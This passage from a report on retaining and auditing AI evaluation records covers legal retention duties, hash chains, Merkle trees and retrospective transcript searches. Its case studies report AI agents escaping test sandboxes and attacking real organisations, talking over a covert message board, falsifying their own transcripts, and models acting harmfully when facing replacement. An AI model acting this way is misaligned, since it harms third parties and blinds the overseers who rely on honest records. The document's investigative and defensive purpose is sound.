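Congress may override parts of these state laws. In July 2026, six members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes as a risk-based national framework. Licensed verification organisations would continually assess the largest developers, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The bill would also displace state laws that impose new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties, which could include most of the state rules described here.

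The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as still pending there in September, so companies have to plan for the state laws as they stand.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who must comply | What they must keep | For how long | Who can ask for it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 to 55 and Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with more duties for systemic risk | Technical documentation, including evaluation results | No period for the provider; ten years from market placement for a foreign provider's representative | AI Office and national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
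| EU Code, Measure 10.1: descriptions | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Descriptions of architecture, integration, evaluations and safety mitigations | Ten years from market placement | AI Office | None in the Code; fines come from the Act |
| EU Code, Measure 10.1: decisions | The same signatories | Processes, measures, key decisions and justifications | Not stated | AI Office | As above |
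| EU Code, Measure 9.4 | The same signatories | Information about serious incidents | Five years from the document or the incident, whichever is later | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities receive incident reports | As above |
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations | Unredacted versions of published documents | Five years | No express power to demand it | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
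| New York, RAISE Act from 2027 | Developers above 10^26 operations | Unredacted versions of published documents | Five years | No express power to demand it | $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers above 10^26 operations; audits for large ones | Unredacted documents; audit report | Five years for documents; deployment plus five years for the audit report | Auditor sees unredacted documents; state officials can request the redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million |

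### When a lawsuit is likely

American courts impose a separate duty that can cover every file in an evaluation record. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve evidence relevant to that suit, even if its normal schedule calls for deletion. The company's lawyers usually identify the people and systems that have the evidence, send those people a litigation hold, which is a written instruction specifying what to keep, and have engineers turn off automatic deletion. The hold lasts until the dispute is over.

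Suppose the invented company deletes transcripts after 90 days. The cyber test ended on 11 March, so the last transcripts would disappear on 9 June. On 25 May, the company learns that someone has used checkpoint 9 to break into a hospital's network, and on 20 June the hospital's lawyer writes to threaten a lawsuit. The company can't safely argue that its duty to keep the transcripts began with the letter, because a court could well find that it should have expected a lawsuit on 25 May, when the transcripts still existed.

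Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what federal courts can do about the loss. It applies only if the company should have preserved electronic information, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and can't restore or replace it. If an outside evaluator has a complete copy of the 200 transcripts, the hospital can get them from the evaluator, so the court imposes no penalty under this rule.

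If the transcripts are gone, the court asks whether their loss harmed the hospital's case. The hospital might have used them to show that the company had evidence of the model attacking real networks. If the court finds harm, it can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the hospital present evidence about the deletion to the jury.

A judge can impose the harshest measures only after finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of the information. The judge can then presume that the lost transcripts were unfavourable to the company, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the case against the company without a trial. Even serious carelessness isn't enough. A company that lost 200 transcripts because staff forgot about a deletion schedule could therefore face much lighter consequences than one whose executive ordered them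 erased. A dated litigation hold helps to show that the company took reasonable steps to preserve the information.

The rule doesn't punish the company for failing to create a record, for example because nobody checked whether the simulated network was closed. It also doesn't punish routine deletion before the company had reason to expect a lawsuit. It therefore can't replace a retention rule for ordinary evaluations, most of which will never lead to a lawsuit.

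### The New York Times order and deleted chats

A duty to preserve evidence can conflict with a promise to delete data. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had used its articles without permission. OpenAI normally erased a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it. The news organisations in the case argued that these deleted conversations might contain evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their work.

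On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside output data that it would otherwise delete. The order covered consumer versions of ChatGPT and many API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers whose agreements meant that OpenAI never stored their data. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

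Both sides had reasonable concerns. The publishers couldn't identify particular deleted conversations without seeing them, and no court can recover a conversation once OpenAI has erased it. But the order also made OpenAI keep a vast number of private conversations that had nothing to do with journalism, even though users had been told that OpenAI would delete them.

The parties later agreed to end the general duty as of 26 September 2025, and Wang approved the agreement in October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside and continue preserving data from accounts the Times had flagged. This is better for most users, but the publishers accepted it only after OpenAI had preserved more than four months of conversations.

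Safety evaluations usually use invented scenarios, so a company can keep the transcripts for years without breaking its promise to delete user data. Keeping incident records and the logs of a deployed filter is more likely to conflict with that promise, because they may contain real conversations. The company should store these separately from evaluation transcripts, so that it can place a legal hold on one set without having to keep the other. Its deletion promise should also state that a court order or legal duty can delay deletion.

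### The invented company's files in 2031 and 2036

Suppose the invented company is a large American developer that has signed the EU Code. It released checkpoint 9 in the EU and the United States on 30 March 2026, published a partly redacted system card the same day, and faces no lawsuit. From 1 January 2027, New York's Act would also require the company to publish a framework and report serious incidents involving its existing models. The Act requires a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model, so its five-year rule wouldn't cover the March 2026 system card.

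| File | 1 January 2031 | 1 January 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed description of the cyber test, including the 31.0% | Required | Required until 30 March |
| Description of the cyber filter | Required | Required until 30 March |
| Passages blacked out in the system card | Required until 30 March | Not required |
| Decision record, including the waiver and the dissent | Company must keep track of the decision, but no period is stated | Same |
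| Illinois audit reports from 2028 | Required | Required if the company still had a frontier model on sale on or after 1 January 2031 |
| The 200 transcripts | No period stated, though the AI Office may ask for samples | Same |
| Weights of checkpoint 7, harness code and grader | No rule requires them | No rule requires them |

The company could therefore comply with every fixed retention period and still be unable to support its own description of the test. In 2036, the AI Office could read that the model passed 62 of 200 runs, but nobody could regrade the answers, search the transcripts for signs of internet access or run checkpoint 7 again. If the company had sold checkpoint 9 until the end of 2031, New York's original rule would have required it to keep the details needed to repeat the procedure, but not the weights, until the end of 2036.

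The company should set its own period for the files that the law leaves out. A sensible minimum for the transcripts, harness code and grader is ten years, as for the description, or until five years after the company withdraws the model, whichever is later. The weights of checkpoint 7 are more sensitive because anyone who steals them gets a model without the cyber filter. The company therefore needs to balance the value of keeping them for a future retest against the risk of theft.

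## Storing records so that gaps and alterations show

Keeping records for a long time is of little use if somebody can secretly edit or remove them. After an accident, an employee with access to the invented company's database could change the entry for its simulated network from "not checked" to "closed" in seconds. The company can't always prevent this, but it can store its records so that other people would notice any edit or removal.

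### What to store besides the score

An auditor can use the transcripts to recheck the 31.0% with the original version of the grader and to see why the agent got that score. UK AISI points out that transcripts can reveal that an agent failed because of a bug or because it refused the task, neither of which reflects what it can do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it used AI tools to find and fix examples of cheating in its own tests.

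To repeat the test, the company would also have to keep the task set, the harness code, the weights and an image of the environment, which is a complete copy of the simulated machines' disks. A script that rebuilds those machines isn't a safe substitute if it downloads the newest version of each program, because next year it will build a different network.

### What storage costs

In 2026, after its models broke into real companies' systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training environments and other internal work. The collection would take up about 48 terabytes if transcripts averaged 100 kilobytes, or about 4.8 petabytes if they averaged 10 megabytes, which is plausible for long agent runs.

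Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* gives US rates that work out at about $0.020 per gibibyte per month for standard storage and $0.0012 for archive storage. (A gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte.)

| Assumed size of a transcript | Total | Standard storage, per year | Archive storage, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobytes | 48 terabytes | $10,750 | $645 |
| 10 megabytes | 4.8 petabytes | $1.1 million | $64,500 |

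Finout lists similar rates for Amazon and Microsoft in May 2026. These prices are for storage alone, and keeping a second copy would double the cost. Reading the files back costs extra, which matters because a retrospective review has to read everything. With Amazon's cheapest archive, retrieving the larger collection would take about two days and cost roughly $11,000.

Even the highest figure is small for a company that spends billions on computing. Keeping the invented company's 200 transcripts, at 10 megabytes each, in standard storage would cost less than 50 cents a year. Cost is therefore a weak reason to delete evaluation transcripts, although privacy or security may be a good one.

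### Hash chains

The simplest protection is an append-only log, which lets people add entries but not change or delete them. To correct a mistake, someone adds a new entry that refers to the old one. But whoever administers the storage can often switch this protection off, so the log also needs a way to reveal changes.

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry covers both its contents and the previous entry's hash:

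*h*(*n*) = SHA-256( entry *n*, *h*(*n* − 1) )

Suppose entry 40 contains the words "not checked". If someone changes them to "closed", the entry no longer matches its hash. The forger can replace that hash, but then entry 41 no longer matches its own hash, which depends on the old one. To hide the change, the forger has to recompute every later hash in the log.

Someone who alters an entry in a hash chain can use a computer to recalculate every later hash in moments. The change can then be detected only if somebody else has kept a copy of one of the original later hashes. Deleting the last ten entries is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

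Ojewale and colleagues built their audit trail around a hash chain. Their design has three layers:

- **Capture.** Small programs called emitters report events from the tools that engineers already use, such as a saved checkpoint, an evaluation or a change to the live settings. People enter approvals, waivers and attestations themselves.
- **Store.** The log gives each event a time and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, then adds it to the chain.
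- **Use.** An auditor checks the chain and filters the events by identifier, for instance to find out which settings were live on a given day.

An industry can add its own rules to the shared format. In one of the paper's examples, the log must contain an approval before any deployment. The invented company could also require an evaluation with the same checkpoint hash as the deployment. That rule would have flagged checkpoint 9 before its release.

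The paper's small open-source prototype writes events to a text file and starts the chain from a fixed word. Its checking function recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch. The full design allows for signatures and outside timestamps, but the prototype has neither, so anyone who can edit the file could rebuild the chain from the fixed word or cut off its end, and the check would still pass. The paper's claim that an auditor can use this check to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log is therefore too strong for the prototype.

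The paper shows that engineers can add such a log to common tools with a few lines of code, but not that the log would withstand tampering by a determined insider or help an investigator find the truth faster. It also doesn't measure how much the prototype slows a system down or report a trial with auditors. Ojewale and colleagues call for field experiments.

### Merkle trees and outside timestamps

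An auditor has to work through all the entries to check a hash chain, but a Merkle tree lets the company prove that one record belongs to a collection without showing her the others.

Suppose a company has eight transcripts, A to H. It hashes each one, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. It repeats this to get two, then one, called the root. To prove that transcript C is in the collection, the company gives the auditor C and three hashes: one for D, one for A and B together, and one for E to H together. She hashes C, then combines the result with each of the three in turn, hashing each time. If the final hash matches the root she already has, C is in the collection and nobody has changed it.

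Doubling the collection adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for one record among a million needs about twenty hashes, or 640 bytes, and a proof for one among Anthropic's 481 million would need 29 hashes.

The auditor needs a trustworthy copy of the root from before anyone had a reason to cheat. The company can send the root to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the date, or to an outside evaluator. Neither recipient can work out the transcripts from the root. If the invented company had sent the root on 13 March, when it accepted the result, a transcript that someone edited in June would no longer match that copy.

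A timestamp proves that a document existed by a certain date, but not that it was the only version. On 2 March, the company could have timestamped one plan with a threshold of 35% and another with 30%. Once it knew the score was 31.0%, it could produce the first plan and withhold the second. Withholding a plan is harder if every plan goes into one numbered log and the same outsider receives the log's root each day.

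### Entries that are false or missing

An intact log can still be wrong. If an engineer had written "closed" on 11 March without checking, the hashes would preserve her mistake. An AI agent has already partly falsified a transcript, and hashes would preserve a transcript like that too. They also can't reveal an event that nobody logged.

Sequence numbers reveal some omissions. If the harness numbers each run before it starts, a log that goes from 87 to 89 has a gap. But a run started outside the harness never gets a number, so omitting it from the log leaves no gap.

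The company therefore needs a count from a second system, preferably one that different people administer. A computing cluster's scheduler counts the jobs it starts, and the server that runs the model counts requests and tokens. Suppose the scheduler lists 203 jobs for the cyber test, while the evaluation record contains 200 runs. Someone may have repeated the three crashed runs and discarded the results, or the extra jobs could be harmless trials of the harness. The company should compare the counts within days, while the engineers still remember what the extra jobs were.

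In its July 2026 review, Anthropic overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. It found them in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and they included a fourth break-in. Counting the connected runs in the network's own logs might have revealed the omission in July.

### Proving which model took the test

An auditor may trust the log and still wonder whether the 200 runs used checkpoint 7. The easiest way to check is to run the model herself, but the company may not give her the weights. Two techniques could give her some assurance without the weights.

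A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation gave a certain result while hiding some of its inputs. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them, much as a hash does. It can then prove that a model with those weights produced a particular output from a particular prompt.

These proofs are very slow to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. If each proof took 15 minutes and covered 2,000 tokens, the invented company's runs of up to 400 million tokens could need 200,000 proofs, which would keep one machine busy for nearly six years. Leading models are also much larger. The auditor could more realistically choose a small random sample of outputs after the test and ask for proofs of those.

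Trusted hardware is much faster. Some chips can run software in a sealed area that the machine's operator can't normally read or change. The chip signs a hash of that software with a key that the manufacturer controls or certifies. The software can report the hashes of the weights and tasks along with the score. Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of protection on Nvidia's H100 chip and found that it slowed typical language model queries by less than 10%.

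An auditor who relies on protected hardware has to trust its manufacturer, and researchers with physical access to such hardware have extracted secret keys from it. This is a serious weakness because the company under audit usually owns the machines or rents them from a partner. A simulated network of several machines is also harder to seal than a list of questions.

The company could use either technique to prove a result that is true but misleading. It could run the cyber test four times and prove only the lowest score, or test checkpoint 7 and sell checkpoint 9. The auditor still needs the count of runs and the lineage table to detect this.

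### Amending published documents

A company also needs to preserve old versions of its system cards and safety frameworks, because other people may have relied on them. Each version should stay available under its own number, and each new one should give the date, the changes and the reasons. The date has to be a calendar date. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* has the line "Updated: 4 days ago", and a reader of a saved copy can't tell from that line when the page was updated.

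Anthropic's correction of its account of the 2026 break-ins is a good example. In its post of 30 July, Anthropic promised an update if any details changed. It had concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures, and that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In its later assessment, Anthropic restated the claim about Claude's belief and withdrew it. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards seeing a simulation despite considerable evidence to the contrary. It also explained that it had made the error by relying on what Claude said it believed while working quickly to disclose the incidents.

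Readers can see what Anthropic thought in July, what it thinks now and why it changed its mind. But the correction is a separate document, so the original post should link to it for anyone who finds only the original.

OpenAI handled its report on GPT-4.5 less well. TechCrunch reported in February 2025 that hours after releasing the model, OpenAI had removed a line from the report saying that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model. Many safety commitments apply only to frontier models, so even if OpenAI had a good reason for the change, such as correcting a poor choice of words, readers needed to know that the description had changed and why.

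The reason for changing a policy can affect how people read older records. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate the policy, published an explanation. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, he wrote that the old commitments had created pressure to underplay models' capabilities in internal risk assessments. Readers of assessments from before the change should take that pressure into account. Transformer strongly criticised the new policy, and could do so in detail because Anthropic had announced and explained the change.

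### Keeping the weights

Without the weights, nobody can run an old model again, however good the other records are. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models for at least the lifetime of the company. The promise also covers models deployed for significant internal use from then on.

Anthropic's reasons include research on past models, the interests of users who value a particular model, and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences about being replaced. Safety is another reason, because some Claude models took harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. When Anthropic retires a model, it will interview the model about its development and use, and keep the transcript with a report on the model's deployment.

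The promise doesn't cover everything needed to check an evaluation. A company with the same policy would have to keep checkpoint 9, which it released, but not checkpoint 7, which was used for the cyber test. The phrase "the lifetime of Anthropic" also doesn't specify what would happen to the weights if Anthropic failed or another company bought it.

A developer can keep a model's weights without letting outsiders use the model. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to developers on request. Anthropic hasn't committed to doing this for every model, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

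A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up two terabytes, which cost only about $450 a year to store at Google's standard rate. Protecting such a valuable file from theft for decades would cost far more.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called Anthropic's measures "steps beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs". OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but has kept it available to developers through the API for now. This doesn't settle what will happen to the weights when OpenAI removes the API version too. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum asked the company to publish a clear policy on this.

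xAI took a different approach with Grok 2.5, an older model whose weights it uploaded for anyone to download, as reported by Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*. Once many people have copies, the model no longer depends on the company's survival. But the company can't recall it, and anyone can run it without the original filters.

### Who can see the records

A transcript of a successful attack can serve as instructions for repeating it, and a competitor could profit from the evaluation harness. The company should therefore give each reader only what they need.

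Erasing a user's conversation from a hash-chained log breaks the chain. A company can avoid this by logging only the conversation's hash and storing the text elsewhere. It can then delete the text and add an entry with the date and reason, leaving the chain intact. The company should mix a random string into each conversation before hashing it, and delete that string along with the text. Otherwise someone could guess a short message and use the hash to confirm the guess.

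Ojewale and colleagues propose a similar solution for companies that won't share their logs. A model's developer could give a customer a signed reference to a log entry and a few harmless details, such as the model's version and hash. The customer's auditor could then confirm that both companies' records refer to the same model without reading the developer's files. The paper also recommends logging each export of evidence to show who inspected what and when.

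Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which link auditors' access to how much confidence an audit can provide. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation. An audit at level 4 could rule out significant deception by the company.

The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes level 1 as the peak of current practice. Level 2 involves more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. An auditor at level 1 might accept the invented company's list of 200 runs, while one at level 2 might also ask for the scheduler's count. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

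Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting secrets by showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise documents that the company can't share directly. The auditor would have to trust the summary, so she should test the system on documents she can read in full.

Another proposal is for audit findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For example, a finding about checkpoint 7 could expire as soon as the production servers load a file with a different hash.

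METR has already had some access of this kind. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. For METR's investigation of the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic agreed to let its employees share confidential information and to provide transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. The transcripts from outside that period are especially valuable because METR could use them to find incidents that Anthropic missed.

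## Searching old records for something nobody looked for at the time

The invented company's auditor still wants to know whether the model reached the real internet in any of its 200 runs. The record lists the observed environment as "not checked", so she has to look in the transcripts. But each run could use up to two million tokens, and one person might need ten years of full-time work to read them all. She needs a retrospective review that narrows the search without missing any runs in which the model did reach the internet.

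### The procedure

Here are the seven steps of a review, applied to her question.

1. State a question that a search could answer. "Did the model misbehave?" is too vague. The auditor could ask whether any command in the cyber test received a reply from a machine outside the simulated network.
2. List every place where relevant records may be. Besides the 200 transcripts, she should look for trial runs of the earlier prompts, jobs in the cluster scheduler's list that have no transcript, firewall logs, and copies that outside evaluators hold.
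3. Define a hit before searching. The model might have tried to contact an outside machine, received a reply, or changed something on somebody else's system. The auditor's question concerns replies, but she should count all three separately.
4. Scan everything with a cheap test that is deliberately too broad. A short program can flag every transcript that contains a public internet address, even though many of those addresses will only be links in documentation.
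5. Review what the scan flagged. A model can do the first reading, but a person should confirm every serious hit and check some of the transcripts that the model dismissed.
6. Estimate what the search missed, by reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts and checking whether the scan catches hits that are already known.
7. Correct the public account. A hit would reopen the release decision under the company's own conditions, and the 31.0% might change if the model had found a flag online. The company should warn anyone whose systems the model touched without waiting for the search to finish.

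### Anthropic's first scan

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic started searching its own cyber evaluations for similar incidents on 23 July. It stopped all cyber evaluations that day after finding transcripts in which Claude may have reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents. On 27 July it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the partner that had built the tests. It published its account on 30 July.

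The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access. The three incidents involved six runs, four of which attacked the same company. At about one run in 23,500, someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach at first had not noticed the break-ins and might never have found out without the search.

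The search missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth break-in. Staff found it in August while assembling files for METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and happened in January. In July, Anthropic had written that the earliest incidents happened in April.

Anthropic says the first scan used an agentic search, in which an AI model decides what to look for and which files to open. The company chose this method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. But someone has to compare the files the model opened with a complete list to know which ones it skipped.

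The way Anthropic chose the runs may also have been a weakness. It looked for tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, but the incidents happened because a misconfiguration had connected tests that everyone thought were cut off from it, so beliefs about which tests were connected were a poor guide. By 24 July, Anthropic knew that all three incidents came from Irregular's tests. A list of every run of those tests, whatever their intended network settings, would have included the January run, because Irregular had built that test too.

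Anthropic discovered the gap only because it had to assemble the transcripts again for somebody else. A company can do the same check on purpose by asking a second team to draw up its own list from the computing cluster's records, without seeing the first list, and then comparing the two.

Some relevant records may also belong to other organisations. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a cyber test and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI had run the test and deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's September assessment did not cover the incident, and the company analysed its transcripts separately in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published in October 2026.

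### The scan of 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, far beyond its cyber tests. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of "similar or worse severity", which doesn't rule out less serious cases.

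Checking that the scan finds the four known incidents is useful, but it is only weak evidence that the scan would find others. A scan that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. At 95% confidence, finding all four shows only that the scan catches at least 47% of incidents, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. Even this bound holds only if the four are typical. The people who designed the scan already knew what these incidents looked like, and incidents that nobody has found yet may well be harder to spot.

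A model that reviews transcripts can also be misled by what it reads. While attacking real systems, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested some new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found they would have missed this incident because they accepted that reasoning. The second stage of the large scan caught it, but might have missed a less obvious case.

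One remedy is to show the reviewer the results of the model's commands before showing the model's explanations. Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the results from the incident one at a time, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely than Mythos 5 had been during the run to see signs of a real system.

### What a random sample can rule out

The first stage left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. Suppose a reviewer reads 10,000 of them, chosen at random, and finds no hits. If a fraction *p* of the unflagged transcripts are hits, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, she sets this chance to 5%:

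(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 transcripts, *p* is about 0.03%, and 0.03% of 472 million is about 141,000. The sample therefore can't rule out as many as 141,000 hits among the transcripts that nobody reviewed. This figure is close to the number of runs in the first scan only by coincidence. The real number is probably far lower, but the reviewer would need other evidence to show that.

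Doubling the sample only halves the limit, roughly. She would have to read about 1.4 million transcripts without finding a hit to lower the limit to 1,000 hits, and well over 100 million to lower it to ten. The rule also assumes she recognises every hit she reads. If she recognises only 80% of them, the limit for the original sample rises from 141,000 to about 177,000.

Random samples work much better for finding common behaviour than rare behaviour. In UK AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, so a reader who picked ten of those transcripts at random would have had about a 93% chance of seeing at least one case. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs among 481 million, and a random sample of any practical size would probably miss them.

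For rare events, sampling the riskiest records heavily makes more sense. Suppose 100,000 of the unflagged transcripts came from one partner's cyber tests. If the reviewer read 10,000 of them and found nothing, she could conclude that the group probably contained no more than about 30 hits. She would have learned nothing about the other 472 million transcripts, but she might have good reasons to worry less about them.

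A reviewer can also estimate how many runs a search missed by comparing it with a second search that uses different evidence. For example, a search of transcripts might find 12 runs that reached the internet and a search of firewall logs ten, with eight runs on both lists. The transcript search then found 80% of the runs in the firewall logs. If it also found 80% of all the runs that reached the internet, there were about 15. The two searches found 14 different runs between them, so they probably missed about one. This method works only if the searches miss runs for unrelated reasons. Both could easily miss a run that left few traces anywhere, which would make the estimate too low.

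### Reading a model's intentions from its transcript

Anthropic's scans established what the models had done, but its explanation for their behavior changed between July and September. In July, it blamed the test setup more than the models' alignment (their tendency to act as intended), because it took their talk of a simulation at face value.

In September, it attributed the incidents to two faults in the models as well as the open connection. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. For example, when Mythos 5 saw signs that its targets were real, it remarked several times that its planned next step would succeed either way. That is hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that nobody could get hurt.

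The revision also weakened one encouraging finding. In July, Anthropic had expressed "cautious optimism" because its newest model, an internal research model, stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. When Anthropic later reran the model from points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Anthropic still thinks that these faults are more serious examples of known problems, not a new kind of misalignment. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks or tried to hide what they had done. But the company is judging its own models, and it interpreted the same behaviour more favourably six weeks earlier. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can check its interpretation of the worst case.

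A company that has to publish quickly could avoid this kind of correction by reporting only what the transcripts establish, such as what the model did, when it did it and which systems were affected. It could quote the model's reasoning as something the model wrote, and leave out claims about what the model believed until someone has tested them.

### Six days at OpenAI

Anthropic was searching its own files, but the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to ask OpenAI for everything. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to establish what OpenAI's agents had done and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

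The attack on Hugging Face began during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents taking the test were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an improvised message board inside one of OpenAI's systems, and about 700 joined the attack.

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits, because the early data left too many gaps.

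| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Estimated share of relevant activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | Unknown |
| 5 and 6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Roughly 30% |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A little over 90% |

After the first visit, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. They sent OpenAI a list of further data that would help, but offered to continue with the data they had if they could explain its limits. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting the rest would have taken much longer. It provided a nearly complete set of data only after the second visit had shown how much was missing.

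The first 285 transcripts were also a poor sample because OpenAI had found them by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Such a search favours agents whose part in the attack somebody already understands. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for any ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the message board's location, whether or not the agent appeared to have done anything wrong. With this larger set, the investigators could work out who had written and read each message. They also corrected some mistakes, such as taking "PHASEONE", the name of an agent, for a stage of a project.

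### Estimating how much of the evidence they had

The investigators could measure how complete their transcripts were because the message board was a second record of the same events. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. If the transcripts were complete, every author should have been in them.

On the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators traced only three to their authors. OpenAI later searched more carefully and traced six. It then searched for the authors of about 300 messages concerning the attack and traced 25% of them. The investigators could tell from their small sample that there was a serious gap, but they could not measure it well.

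On the third visit, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity, but only a little over 90% of the activity itself, because many transcripts had parts missing. The 90% estimate fits the sample, since 93 out of 100 gives a 95% interval of about 86% to 97%. The estimate of "well over 95%" is slightly optimistic, because even if all six likely authors are right, the interval for 99 out of 100 starts just below 95%.

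This method can only measure coverage of agents that wrote on that board. Some agents also exchanged information elsewhere, including on outside services, but the investigators' searches suggested that these exchanges were a small share of the communication.

### Missing times and missing activity

The transcripts recorded roughly when each agent started and finished, but not when it took each action. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not recover those times with the time and computing power available. The investigators looked for steps where an agent had seen the real time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between by counting steps. If an agent saw 10:00 at one step and 10:30 sixty steps later, they would date the twentieth step after the first to 10:10.

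To test this, they hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to be close together, so most trials were easy. The worst error was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

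When an agent's container (the closed software environment it worked in) was reset, the agent's recent history disappeared from the transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from a period lost this way. The same agent sent both and later wrote in its reasoning that it had found messages it did not remember sending.

The investigators first calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of what the agents did after finding the board. They considered this too high and settled on 3% to 4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons as confidential, so readers can't check them.

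The board might not be intact either. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, agents had gained enough control of the system to edit or delete messages fairly easily. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and thought it unlikely that the copy had changed much. An earlier fingerprint of the board, held outside OpenAI, would have let them check. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

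### Relying on AI to read the files

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, and the model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They think they could not have done the work in the time available without this help.

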